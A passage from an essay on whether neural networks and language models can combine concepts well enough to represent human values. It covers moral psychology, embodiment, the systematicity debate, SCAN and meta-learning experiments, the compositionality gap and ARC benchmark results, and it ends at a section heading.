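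Mikhail instead argues that people feel horror because they have already, unconsciously, recognised a violent crime. If so, brain damage could weaken the effect of the horror and leave the recognition intact. Koenigs and colleagues used dilemmas that Greene and colleagues had written in 2001, including 25 classed as "personal". By Mikhail's count, 22 of those describe battery or intentional homicide, two involve rape and one is about a failure to rescue someone. On the emotional account, more severe consequences should also produce stronger emotions and make people less willing to intervene. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (2025) found that they made no difference to people's choices.

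Studies of psychopathy, which involves little guilt or empathy, have given mixed evidence on whether moral judgment depends on emotion. In 1995 James Blair reported that psychopathic offenders, unlike other offenders, did not distinguish between acts that are wrong in themselves, such as hitting, and acts that merely break a rule. In 2012 Eyal Aharoni and colleagues tested 109 prisoners with a method that made it harder to give answers just to look good. They found that overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners drew the distinction.

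Later studies also found moral knowledge largely, though not entirely, intact in people with psychopathic traits. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues, 2013) reported that people with strong psychopathic traits differed from others in what they would choose to do, but not in what they judged acceptable. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (Cardinale and Marsh, 2015) found in three studies that such traits impaired judgements about frightening people but hardly affected judgements about injuring them. According to *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024), people with these traits consistently give moral norms less weight when they respond to dilemmas.

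Emotion may matter more for acquiring moral concepts than for keeping them. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before they were 16 months old. Unlike patients who suffer such damage as adults, these two reasoned poorly about moral problems even in the abstract. But two cases can't establish a general rule, and the early damage could have disrupted their learning in ways unrelated to emotion.

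If emotion only makes people care about moral concepts, a machine could master those concepts without caring about them. This wouldn't affect the argument about human values, which concerns only representation. If Prinz is right, a machine without feelings could learn which acts people call wrong, but it could never itself think that an act was wrong, however well it combined concepts.

### The body

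In *Where Mathematics Comes From* (2000), George Lakoff and Rafael Núñez make a similar argument about mathematics, which they say people understand through metaphors drawn from bodily experience. In one metaphor, numbers are collections of objects and adding means putting two collections together. 3 + 4 equals 4 + 3 because the combined collection is the same whichever came first. A collection can't have fewer than zero objects, so negative numbers need another metaphor, in which numbers are points on a path and the negative ones lie behind the starting point.

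This second metaphor can even make sense of imaginary numbers. Multiplying by −1 moves a point to the same distance on the other side of the start, as a half turn would. Two quarter turns make a half turn. If multiplying by i is a quarter turn, then doing it twice is the same as multiplying by −1:

i × i = −1

Someone who has turned around on the spot therefore has some idea of what a square root of −1 could be.

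The proposal explains how an idea that nobody can picture might still mean something to people. But a learner has to know which parts of a metaphor to use. The weight of a pile and the scenery along a path, for example, don't matter in arithmetic. The learner must also recognise that the 3 in the pile and the 3 on the path are the same number, which takes some understanding of number that doesn't come from either experience. Most of the book's evidence comes from analysing mathematical ideas and language, which can't show that people learned the ideas this way.

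Some philosophers have claimed more generally that concepts depend on the senses. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* (2021) traces this claim to Aristotle, who thought people could not think without mental images. John Locke argued that a blind person could never understand colour. Kim (2019) recounts the example of someone blind from birth who might learn that marigolds are yellow but wrongly think "yellow" refers to their texture.

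Studies of people blind from birth show that Locke was mostly wrong. For them, colour is an abstract concept by the definition used here, since they can't perceive anything that red things have in common. Yet *Consensus Paper*, a 2023 review of research on abstract concepts, reports that they know red is closer to orange than to green. The National Eye Institute's *Blind people can't see color, understand it same way sighted people* (2021) summarises an experiment which found that they also know that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why. They could extend this understanding to kinds of object they had never heard of. The science writer Emma Barratt concludes that they almost certainly got this knowledge from language.

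Kim and colleagues asked blind and sighted adults about the size, shape, skin texture and colour of animals. The two groups disagreed most about colour, which sighted people find easiest to put into words. If blind people simply memorised what sighted people told them, they should have done best on colour. Instead, they seemed to infer much of an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it was and where it lived. For example, they could infer that a bat has fur because it is a mammal. Categorisation and induction, two of the general skills in the combination account, had partly made up for the missing sense.

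Sight still seems to contribute something to colour concepts. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people who have been blind since early life also feel that red is heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people do. They also don't know what red looks like. If moral concepts resemble colour concepts in this respect, a machine that has never felt guilt could know a great deal about guilt without knowing how it feels.

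Blind people can touch, hear and move, while a model that learns only from text cannot. So the studies show that people can do without one sense, but leave open whether a mind could do without all of them. More direct evidence about machines comes from a 2021 study by Mostafa Abdou and colleagues, which found that language models trained only on text represented colour words in a way that partly matched how similar the colours look to people.

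Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, observes that the only AI systems that reason well across many subjects are those trained extensively on language. Rothschild thinks language helps because it leaves out most details and keeps those that people care about. Thirty seconds of poor-quality video takes up about as much storage as all of *War and Peace*. If general understanding mainly required learning from perception, we might have expected systems trained on video without language to do better than language models. Rothschild leaves open how far language shapes human thinking.

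### Culture

Most people learn their abstract concepts from others rather than having to invent them. The Indian mathematician Brahmagupta set out rules for calculating with zero in 628, and European merchants managed without it for centuries afterwards. A modern child learns about zero in primary school, though she is no cleverer than those merchants were. Joseph Henrich, who proposed the theory of costly displays in religion, argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans owe their abilities less to individual intelligence than to knowledge accumulated over many generations, and that no one could work out even a small part of this knowledge alone.

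The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018) that people also inherit ways of thinking from their culture. Reading is the clearest example. Writing is too recent for humans to have evolved a capacity for reading, yet practised readers take in a word at a glance. More controversially, Heyes claims that children also learn from other people how to imitate and how to work out what others are thinking. If she is right, some of the "general skills" in the combination account may be partly cultural.

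But learners have to do some work to inherit a concept. Children can recite "seven" before they can count out seven fish. Someone also has to think of a concept before others can inherit it. Henrich could reply that inventors build new concepts from inherited parts, as Lemkin did with "genocide". That reply would make combining concepts part of cultural inheritance.

People also revise what they inherit. May gives the example of Americans' attitudes to gay people, which improved within a few decades across age groups, ethnicities and religious denominations. No authority simply announced a new rule. May thinks a larger cause was that people learned that relatives and friends they loved were gay, and then noticed that they were being inconsistent. They could have resolved this by rejecting those loved ones, but many came to accept all gay people instead.

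If people get most abstract concepts from others, a system trained on human text could learn them from that text. Books contain definitions of justice, arguments about it and examples of it, as well as methods such as how to write a proof or weigh evidence. The system would not have to build each concept from scratch, which partly answers the worry that AI systems combine concepts poorly. But it would still need to understand the concepts and methods well enough to apply them to new cases. Text also leaves out some of what children learn from living with other people, such as what a promise is, which they learn partly when someone breaks one.

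### Where the accounts conflict

Mikhail contradicts the claim that general reasoning is enough for morality, though he agrees that people compose moral thoughts. Innate moral rules, like innate integers, would give people more to start from, but people would still have to combine concepts to apply them. Prinz's view is a deeper challenge because it implies that no arrangement of unemotional concepts could amount to the concept WRONG. One could still accept his view and count a feeling as one of the parts of WRONG.

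Haidt's claim is compatible with composition, because a flash of horror at the footbridge case, however quick, depends on having understood who would push whom. The idea that all meaning requires perception is also compatible with people combining concepts, but it would rule out understanding in a machine trained only on text, however well it combined words. Lakoff and Núñez suggest where people get some of the concepts they combine, and Henrich and Heyes add that other people have usually combined many of those concepts already.

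## Whether neural networks can be trained to follow rules of combination

According to nearly all of these accounts, people have to combine concepts, wherever the concepts come from. The argument about human values therefore depends partly on whether neural networks can combine them too. This is hard to test with everyday language, because almost any combination may already appear in the trillions of words a model was trained on. Researchers can test it more cleanly by training small networks on tiny artificial languages, because they then know exactly which combinations were in the training data.

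### The dilemma of 1988

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn presented a dilemma to researchers who used neural networks to explain the mind. If a network only learns associations, it might be able to represent the dog chasing the cat but not the cat chasing the dog, so it fails to explain why people who can think one can think the other. If the network instead contains symbols and rules for combining them, it may explain systematic thought, but only because it is a symbol system built from neuron-like parts, and the language of thought hypothesis already offered that explanation.

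Fodor and Pylyshyn did not deny that a network could behave systematically, but they also wanted an explanation of why systematicity occurs. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, illustrate this with an imaginary language of only four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb, where R could mean "sees" and the letters could name two people. A mind could store the four sentences as an unanalysed list and use the language perfectly. But if every speaker knew all four, the list would not explain why, since a list could just as easily have three items. A mind that builds its sentences from a, b and R gets all four unless an extra rule excludes one, so even a symbol system is systematic only by default.

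Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) point out that most tests of neural networks in recent work look only at outputs, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn were arguing about how a system represents things.

Only half of the dilemma is a problem for AI. A network that turned out to contain a symbol system would not be a rival to Fodor's theory, but it would still combine concepts. The problem is that a network might instead learn associations that match the rules for familiar combinations but fail for unfamiliar ones.

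### Smolensky's reply

Paul Smolensky agreed that neural networks are not automatically systematic, and designed a kind of network that would be. The network attaches a concept to a role by multiplying the pattern of numbers that represents the concept by the pattern that represents the role. Suppose that it represents a dog by (1, 2), a cat by (3, 1), the role of chaser by (1, 1) and the role of the one chased by (1, −1). These numbers are invented, and a real network would use many more in each pattern.

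To represent the dog as the chaser, the network multiplies each of the dog's numbers by each of the role's numbers. The result is a table with the rows 1, 1 and 2, 2. The cat as the one chased gives the rows 3, −3 and 1, −1. The thought that the dog is chasing the cat is the sum of the two tables:

[1 1; 2 2] + [3 −3; 1 −1] = [4 −2; 3 1]

where a semicolon separates the rows. If the cat is chasing the dog, the sum is [4 2; 3 −1], so the network doesn't confuse the two thoughts.

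The network can also separate the thought into its parts. To find the chaser, it multiplies the numbers in each row by the numbers for that role and adds the results. The first row gives 4 × 1 + (−2) × 1 = 2 and the second gives 3 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 4. The answer, (2, 4), is the dog's pattern doubled. The same procedure works for any concept in any role, including a concept the network has just acquired.

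Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that the dog is not a part of this thought. A sentence about a dog contains the word "dog", but none of the four numbers in the sum stands for the dog. They argued that parts which are not present can't cause anything, and so can't explain why thinking is systematic. Other researchers proposed further networks, but in 1994 *On being systematically connectionist* said it was generally unclear whether any of them met the challenge. *Systematicity* compared networks with people and found that two widely used kinds generalised less than people did, and that networks of Smolensky's kind overcame this limitation.

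Smolensky built the roles into his network, so his reply shows that a network can combine concepts systematically, but not that an ordinary network would learn to do so from examples.

### Learning to jump twice

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested ordinary networks with a set of commands called SCAN. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, generated 20,910 commands from 13 words and paired each with the actions that carry it out. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" means

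LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK

because "opposite left" requires two left turns before the jump.

They used recurrent networks, which take in a command one word at a time and were then the leading method in machine translation. They tried 180 designs. In each experiment they withheld some commands from training and tested the networks on those.

| Commands withheld from training | Accuracy of the best design |
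|---|---|
| A random 20% | 99.8% |
| Those that need 24 to 48 actions (training stopped at 22) | 20.8% |
| Every longer command containing "turn left" | 90.3% |
| Every longer command containing "jump" | 1.2% |

In the last experiment, the networks were trained on "jump" by itself thousands of times and on "walk", "run" and "look" in every kind of combination, but they still couldn't carry out "jump twice". They did much better with "turn left", apparently because the action of turning left also occurs in commands such as "walk left", so they had been trained on it as part of longer sequences.

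The networks had learned something, because the random test also required them to handle new commands. But they needed many examples. After training on eight combinations that included "jump", the best network got 38.3% of the others right, and after 32 it got 88.4%. A learner that knew "twice" means doing an action two times could have followed "jump twice" without any of these examples.

Lake and Baroni also compared a network's internal patterns for different words. Its pattern for "run" was similar to those for "look" and "walk", with scores of 0.73 and 0.65 on a scale where 1 means that two patterns point in the same direction. The closest match for "jump" scored only 0.15. The network had not categorised jumping with the other actions, so it failed to compose "jump" with "twice" as it had learned to do with "run".

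One network carried out "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left". It is hard to imagine a person understanding the longer command but not the shorter one.

Other kinds of network did somewhat better over the next two years. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes a test in which convolutional networks, a type developed mainly for images, did better than recurrent ones but made errors that followed no pattern. These results are now dated because none of the networks was a transformer or had any training aimed at combination.

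### Practice on 100,000 small languages

In 2017 Lake and Baroni suggested that networks might learn general rules if they practised on many different problems with similar rules. *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) tested this idea and compared the trained network with people.

Their participants learned an invented language whose instructions stand for rows of coloured circles. Four words name colours, such as "dax" for red, "wif" for green and "lug" for blue. Three other words are rules:

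- "fep" repeats the colour before it three times, so "dax fep" is red red red.
- "blicket" puts the colour before it on both sides of the colour after it, so "wif blicket dax" is green red green.
- "kiki" swaps whatever comes before it with whatever comes after it, so "dax kiki lug" is blue red.

One rule can apply to the output of another. In "wif blicket dax kiki lug", the first three words give green red green, and "kiki" then puts the blue from "lug" in front, which gives blue green red green.

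Twenty-five people studied 14 examples, which stayed on the screen, and then answered ten new instructions. They gave exactly the right row of coloured circles 80.7% of the time. In about a quarter of their errors, they gave one circle for each word, as if every word named a colour.

The network was a small transformer with about 1.4 million weights. It trained on 100,000 episodes, each with its own randomly generated language. In each episode, the network received 14 examples and a new instruction as one long input, and had to produce the right row of colours. Remembering that "dax" meant red did not help, because "dax" would probably mean something else in the next episode. Only a general method for working out a language from its examples would keep reducing the error. Lake and Baroni call this training meta-learning for compositionality. After training, they froze the weights and gave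 the network the language that people had learned, which they had kept out of the training episodes.

The network was right 82.4% of the time when it chose its answers at random according to the probabilities it gave them. When it always gave its most probable answer, the best of ten training runs got every instruction right. The method also nearly solved the old problem with "jump". A standard transformer got 99.27% of those SCAN commands wrong, while the same type of network got only 0.22% wrong after practising with words whose meanings kept changing.

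The closeness of 82.4% to 80.7% is less impressive because Lake and Baroni, who wanted a model of human behaviour, replaced some of the correct answers in training with typical human mistakes, at roughly the rate people make them. The perfect run is better evidence that the network could follow the rules, though it covers only ten instructions in one language.

Lake and Baroni wrote that they had "successfully" addressed Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. They also stated that their method lets a standard network follow new instructions only in episodes of the same general kind as those it trained on. In SCAN, for instance, the network got every command wrong when the test required longer sequences of actions than it had trained on.

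Russin and colleagues describe two ways to interpret this limit. If people can combine concepts in kinds of problem they have never practised, the network is an inadequate model of them. Alternatively, people may also learn to combine concepts through practice, and do it well only in familiar kinds of problem. Lake and Baroni find this plausible, since children get better at learning words as they grow and people need years of schooling to master algebra or logic. They don't claim that children learn as their network did, from a long series of artificial grammars.

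### Failures close to the training examples

The first critics looked for mistakes that did not appear in the 2023 results. Woydt and colleagues reported in 2025 that the network failed on several examples that required composition. Goodale and Mascarenhas then tested a version that Lake and Baroni had trained without the human mistakes and described as perfectly systematic.

One test used the examples from the human experiment with 100 new, randomly generated instructions. The network was given each instruction with every assignment of words to colours. It got 51 instructions right under every assignment, 24 under only some and 25 under none.

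Goodale and Mascarenhas closely examined one instruction that the network had got wrong. It used the same three rules as an instruction the network had got right and differed only in its first colour word. The network answered it correctly for 46% of the colour assignments. When they wrote to Lake about this, he suggested shuffling the examples in case the original order was the problem, and that raised the figure to 64%. But neither the order of the examples nor the colours should matter to a learner who has worked out the rules. With the original order, the network was right 62% of the time when the colour it had to use in a new way was green, and 16% when it was yellow.

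The network also had trouble with rules like "fep". It could learn a word that repeats a colour two to eight times, the range covered in its training, but not one that repeats it nine times or leaves it unchanged. Goodale and Mascarenhas trained another network without any rules that produced exactly four circles. It couldn't reliably learn to repeat a colour four times, even though its training had included repeating one three and five times. They strongly suspect that people would have no such difficulty, but they didn't test anyone.

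### What the high scores measure

Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, published a much larger reanalysis. They distinguish three levels of evidence that a network has learned to compose:

- Benchmark evidence is accuracy on a prepared set of questions that resemble the training questions.
- Behavioural evidence comes from changing one feature at a time, such as the length of an instruction, and checking whether the network still applies the rules.
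- Grammar-level evidence would be an explicit set of rules that researchers recover from the network's internal computations and that predicts its answers.

Lake and Baroni's transformer was retrained and tested, along with the three versions they had released. On the benchmark, the retrained transformer got 95.2% of 2,000 new instructions right. These came from 200 languages that were new to it, but in 178 of them, all three rules had patterns that had already occurred together in a training language, with different words. Only one language contained a rule with an unfamiliar pattern. A network could therefore score well by fitting new words into structures it had practised.

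The behavioural tests distinguished between the two possibilities. As instructions lengthened from two words to eight, accuracy fell from 98.4% to 64.5%, even though the training data included instructions and correct answers of all these lengths. Longer instructions might involve harder languages, so Willkomm and colleagues repeated the test with the language and its examples held fixed. Accuracy still fell, from 92.7% at three words to 67.1% at eight. Part of the difficulty was unrelated to rules, because the network listed the colours correctly only 64% of the time when an instruction was just a string of eight colour words, with more than one colour among them.

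Accuracy dropped to 16.3% at nine words, one more than in training, and was below 1% from ten words on. Lake and Baroni had predicted failures like this, but the limit they stated does not cover the decline between two and eight words.

Extra examples also reduced the transformer's accuracy. It answered at least 90% of new instructions correctly when given the usual 14 examples, but only 2% when given 40 examples of the same language. More examples should help a learner infer a rule, but 40 examples also made the input much longer than any the transformer had trained on.

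Willkomm and colleagues tested the network on rules that paired two familiar patterns never seen together in training, and it applied them correctly 95% of the time. They also tested rules that differed from the training rules in one respect. In one case, they put a rule word like "fep" before the colour word, though in training it had always come after. Accuracy was only 45%, even though the examples showed the new position as often as examples show any rule. In another test, the examples together implied that "dax" meant blue followed by yellow. When the instruction was "dax" alone, the network always gave a single colour, as every colour word in training had required. The network seems to have become very good at recombining familiar structures without gaining a general ability to learn rules from examples.

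### Right about the parts and wrong about the whole

The most telling test stays inside everything the network had practised. It uses two rules, f and g, each of which joins what comes before it to what comes after it. Rule f reverses the order of the two pieces and g keeps it. The instruction below has colour names in place of the invented words:

red f blue g green f yellow

A learner has to know which rule to apply first. The examples determine this, and in this language the grouping is the same as in the sum a − b × c − d, where multiplication comes first and the subtractions then go from left to right. The steps are:

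1. Apply g to blue and green, which keeps their order: blue green.
2. Apply the first f to red and that result, which puts red last: blue green red.
3. Apply the other f to that result and yellow, which puts yellow first: yellow blue green red.

Willkomm and colleagues also gave the network the two halves of this problem as separate instructions. They ran 5,000 trials, all with examples that showed both rules and their combinations in pairs.

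| Instruction | Correct answer | Network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| red f blue g green | blue green red | 100% |
| blue green red f yellow | yellow blue green red | 98.8% |
| red f blue g green f yellow | yellow blue green red | 0% |

The network could do steps 1 and 2 together, and it could do step 3 when somebody else had done the earlier steps, but it never did all three. The whole instruction has seven words, which is within the range of its training, and the network could reproduce all 14 examples. It could also handle three rules in a row, because it answered perfectly when all three were f.

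In about 80% of trials, the network answered yellow green blue red, which is what three uses of f would produce. It had in effect treated g as f, although it had handled g correctly in the shorter instruction. Grouping the words differently can't explain this answer, because g stands between blue and green and so keeps blue ahead of green under any grouping.

The version trained without human mistakes also scored 0%, so those mistakes can't be the cause. But its errors were more reasonable. In 54% of trials it gave the answer that would be right if f came before g, and in another 36% it gave an answer that fits some other grouping. This version got the order of the rules wrong, but not what the rules did. It was still inconsistent, because it grouped the words correctly when given only the first part.

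Accuracy was higher on other mixtures of f and g. With three rules, the retrained transformer's accuracy on the remaining mixtures ranged from 26.1% to 98.8%. The result therefore doesn't rule out that the network can chain different rules, but it does show that even near-perfect accuracy on the parts of a problem may not predict accuracy on the whole.

These networks are very small, do only one task, and handle each instruction in a single pass, without writing down intermediate results. Willkomm and colleagues suggest that larger models might have a similar problem, but they didn't test any. They also trained each network only once, though the versions that Lake and Baroni released failed in much the same way.

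Nobody knows how well people would do on the chain of f and g. The participants in 2023 answered ten instructions after studying in gradual stages, and some of those instructions combined two rules. They might well find three rules confusing, especially if they had to work out for themselves which to apply first. If most people, like the network, got each part right but the combination wrong, the network would be a better model of human thinking than its critics think, though it still wouldn't be following the rules.

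### Whether to ask for a guarantee

People got about a fifth of the instructions wrong in Lake and Baroni's 2023 study, so a network that is supposed to think as people do shouldn't be expected to behave perfectly. Lake and Baroni conclude that people are not purely rule-following machines either. Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that this addresses a different question. Someone who has had a bad experience with a man called Bill might stumble over "Ann introduced Bill to Claire", but would still have the ability to understand it. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted an explanation of that underlying ability, which a network doesn't provide by copying people's mistakes.

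The distinction between an ability and its exercise is fair, but it could excuse any failure unless there is some way to recognise a slip. Slips usually come and go, so a person who misadds a column of figures will often get it right on a second attempt. The transformer failed on all 5,000 chains even though it was given the examples every time, which looks more like a missing ability. The decline with length could be closer to a slip, since people also lose track of long instructions. Doubling the width of the network added only 2.1 percentage points to its benchmark score, which is evidence against a shortage of capacity as the cause of the decline.

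Behaviour alone can't guarantee that a network follows rules of combination, because it could answer every question anyone has tried and fail on the next. Evidence about the grammar inside the network might guarantee it, but researchers have so far traced only fragments of the computation. For example, Lake and two colleagues worked out how a transformer applies a single such rule. Nobody has recovered a whole grammar from one of these networks, and Willkomm and colleagues did not try to.

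A guarantee that a network will follow rules of combination matters for a theory of the human mind, which has to explain why human thought is systematic. An AI system that has to represent human values could do without that guarantee, just as people rely on human translators without having inspected the grammar in their heads. But the system does need to handle unfamiliar combinations reliably, because a moral problem such as the footbridge dilemma can consist entirely of familiar concepts in an unfamiliar arrangement. Checking that the system understands promises and that it understands emergencies would not establish that it understands a promise broken in an emergency.

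Engineers could try to guarantee that a network follows rules of combination by building structure into it, as Smolensky did, or by joining it to a conventional symbol system. Goodale and Mascarenhas think that networks without such built-in constraints neither behave systematically nor explain why minds do. But Lake and Kazuki Irie argued in 2025 that networks can overcome their classic weaknesses if training gives them the incentive and practice to do so.

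Practice helps with language, as the results for "jump" showed, and also with abstract spatial puzzles, to which *Compositional-ARC* (2025) extended the method. But when its researchers removed the demonstrated two-step combinations from training, accuracy on three-step combinations fell from 87% to 21%, according to Willkomm and colleagues. Adding chains of f and g to the training would probably teach a network those chains. It might also teach the network to work out longer chains it had never practised, or the network might still fail on the next unpractised combination. Willkomm and colleagues propose their test as a way to find out.

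## How large language models combine concepts

Lake and Baroni's 2023 network was far smaller than a large language model. Meta's largest Llama 3 model, for example, has 405 billion weights. Large language models can also write out intermediate steps before they answer. The small network's failures therefore don't show that a large model will fail in the same way. Researchers have studied large models by asking them questions with several steps and by examining their internal activity as they answer.

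### The compositionality gap

To say in what year the author of *1984* was born, someone can first recall that George Orwell wrote the book and then that Orwell was born in 1903. In *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2022), Ofir Press and colleagues asked how often a model gets both steps right separately and still gets the combined question wrong. They called this share the compositionality gap:

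gap = W / P

P is the number of combined questions whose parts the model answers correctly, and W is the number of those combined questions it still gets wrong.

Suppose a model is asked about 100 books and correctly names the author of 75. Given the authors' names, it gets 70 birth years right, and for 60 books it gets both steps right. Asked directly for the birth year of each book's author, it answers correctly for 33 of those 60 books and 5 of the others. The gap is the share of the 60 that it got wrong, which is 27/60, or 45%. The other 40 books don't count, because the model lacked at least one of the facts it needed. A model with facts about very few books could therefore have low accuracy and a small gap.

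Press and colleagues found a gap of about 40% in the GPT-3 models. The gap did not shrink in bigger models, which knew more facts but were no better at combining them. It narrowed when the models wrote out the intermediate steps. In 2023 Nouha Dziri and colleagues reported that GPT-4 got only 59% of three-digit multiplications right, and that models did worse as problems needed more steps. Both studies used models that are now several generations old.

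In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) repeated the test with newer models and 18 kinds of question. Some concerned facts, such as the birth year of a film's director. In others, the model had to translate the opposite of an English word into Spanish, or add 100 to a number and double the result. For a Llama 3 model with 3 billion weights, the gap ranged from 20% to 100% depending on the kind of question. They also compared a wider range of models on four kinds of question, with 100 examples of each.

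| Models compared | Gap in the first | Gap in the second |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 with 1 billion and 405 billion weights | 72% | 39% |
| OLMo 2 with 1 billion and 32 billion weights | 74% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini | 49% | 18% |

Increasing model size helped less and less, and the gap was no smaller at 405 billion weights than at 70 billion. Reasoning seems to have helped more in o4-mini, but OpenAI has not published enough about the two models to rule out other causes. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so we can't tell from these figures how large the gap is in the strongest models of late 2026.

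The prompts also made the task harder than an ordinary question would. A prompt usually gave ten examples, such as book titles each followed by a year, and then a new title, with no instructions. The model had to infer that the year was the author's birth year and not, say, the book's publication year. Some wrong answers may therefore come from inferring the wrong task rather than from failing to combine two facts.

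Questions that combine two concepts aren't always harder for a model than questions about one. Radouane, Moreno and Tamine (2026), in *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models*, asked eight models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights about districts in England, for example whether one is far from another and also west of it. The models did better on these questions than on questions about distance or direction alone. The extra condition may help in multiple-choice questions by giving the model another reason to reject a wrong option. But without step-by-step reasoning, the models' overall accuracy on yes/no questions was only 48% to 56%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the result is weak evidence of how a model combines facts it knows well.

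### Working out a rule from examples

A model can answer correctly without having found the underlying rule, and a combination that looks new may have appeared in its training data. *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs* (Xu, Wang and Wang, 2026) avoided both problems by showing the model every case and asking it to write a program that produces them all.

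Each case paired a string of four letters with a 4 × 4 grid of dots and stars. The first letter was A or B, the second C or D, and so on, so there were 16 possible strings. Each position in the string controlled four cells of the grid. In the easiest version, the first letter controlled the top row, the second letter the next row, and so on. A good program needs only eight entries, each pairing one letter with its four cells. A program that doesn't use the rule might list all 16 grids.

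To score a program, Xu and colleagues counted the letters and cells in its entries. The good program has a size of 8 × (1 + 4) = 40, and the list has a size of 16 × (4 + 16) = 320. Each case that a program gets wrong adds 20 to its size. The score is

100 × (320 − size) / (320 − 40)

so the good program scores 100 and the list scores 0. A short program with two mistakes has a size of 80 and scores about 86. These are the average scores when each letter controlled a row, a 2 × 2 block, a column or four random cells:

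| Model | Row | Block | Column | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 95.7 | 57.1 | 27.3 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.9 | 43.0 | 30.4 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.7 | 47.6 | 14.7 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Someone can solve all four versions the same way, by comparing two strings that differ in one letter and noting which cells change. But the three reasoning models (all except GPT-4o) did well only when the cells that a letter controlled were next to each other in the text. Even shuffling which letter controlled which row reduced o3-mini's score from 95.7 to 73.2. When the researchers described the random rules in words, two other reasoning models wrote correct programs every time, so poor programming doesn't seem to be the cause.

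Stating a rule can be harder than using it. After seeing eight of the row cases, a reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted the other grids perfectly, but its programs scored only 64.5. People also follow many rules of grammar that they can't state. So a low score on the programs is better evidence that a model can't state a rule than that it hasn't learned one.

### Mitchell, Chollet and the ARC puzzles

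In 2019 François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet argued that skill at a familiar task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can improve a system's skill by adding training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new tasks.

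Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute also thought that AI systems lacked abstraction. In a 2022 talk, she said that they had almost no ability to form humanlike concepts, and that this was a main reason they failed in unfamiliar situations. In a 2023 interview with Communications of the ACM, she gave the example that people who know what a bridge over a river is can immediately understand what it means to bridge the gender gap. Some neural networks had beaten the average person on a well-known test of abstract reasoning, but she found that they did so through shortcuts, after training on many examples.

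At the time of the interview, the best program solved 20% of the ARC puzzles, mostly by brute-force search. Mitchell was "pretty convinced" that models like GPT would not solve them very soon. She did not rule out neural networks, but thought they would need a way to handle symbol-like entities, which nobody yet knew how to build.

Her prediction soon proved wrong, as OpenAI's reasoning model o3 could solve most of the original puzzles by the end of 2024. Chollet and colleagues released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in 2025. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reported that the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24%. A year later, four teams passed 85% and the best reached 91.25%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

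ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small video games with no stated rules or goals. The score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with people playing for the first time (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). A system gets 100% if it finishes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

| Date in 2026 | System | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
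|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard set-up | 62.7% |
| October | GPT-6 Astra, with a provider's adapter | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra, with a provider's adapter | 100% |

The first two scores come from Zeng and colleagues, and the third from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. EconoTimes (2026) reports the October score, and Faisal reports the December one.

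The early failures on ARC-AGI-3 involved combining concepts. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a common one, in which a model understood the effect of an action but misunderstood the game as a whole. But a low score could also be due to the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and stores its notes. OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved a longstanding problem in mathematics, did so badly at puzzle games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model did much better when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense a long history.

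Zeng and colleagues changed more of the harness. They had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. With this harness, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 together scored about 99% on the public games, with no change to their weights. Mitchell's view that a system needs something like symbols may be partly right, but here ordinary language models produced the symbols.

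The ARC puzzles therefore no longer show a gap between people and the best AI systems. Their makers keep some games hidden so that a model can't memorise their answers, though it may have practised on similar games. Solving the puzzles doesn't show that a model can extend the concept of a bridge as people do.

In 2024, Melanie Mitchell and Martha Lewis tested analogical reasoning in people and GPT models with letter puzzles. If abcd becomes abce, for example, then ijkl should become ijkm. Some versions reordered the alphabet, which changed the "next" letter. Science News' *Why large language models aren't headed toward humanlike understanding* reports their conclusion that language models did not match people's ability to adapt a skill to new circumstances. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that GPT-4 could solve such puzzles when it could write and run code. Keeping track of positions in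 a shuffled alphabet is partly a matter of counting, so the models may not have failed at analogy itself.

### Churchill in a rowboat

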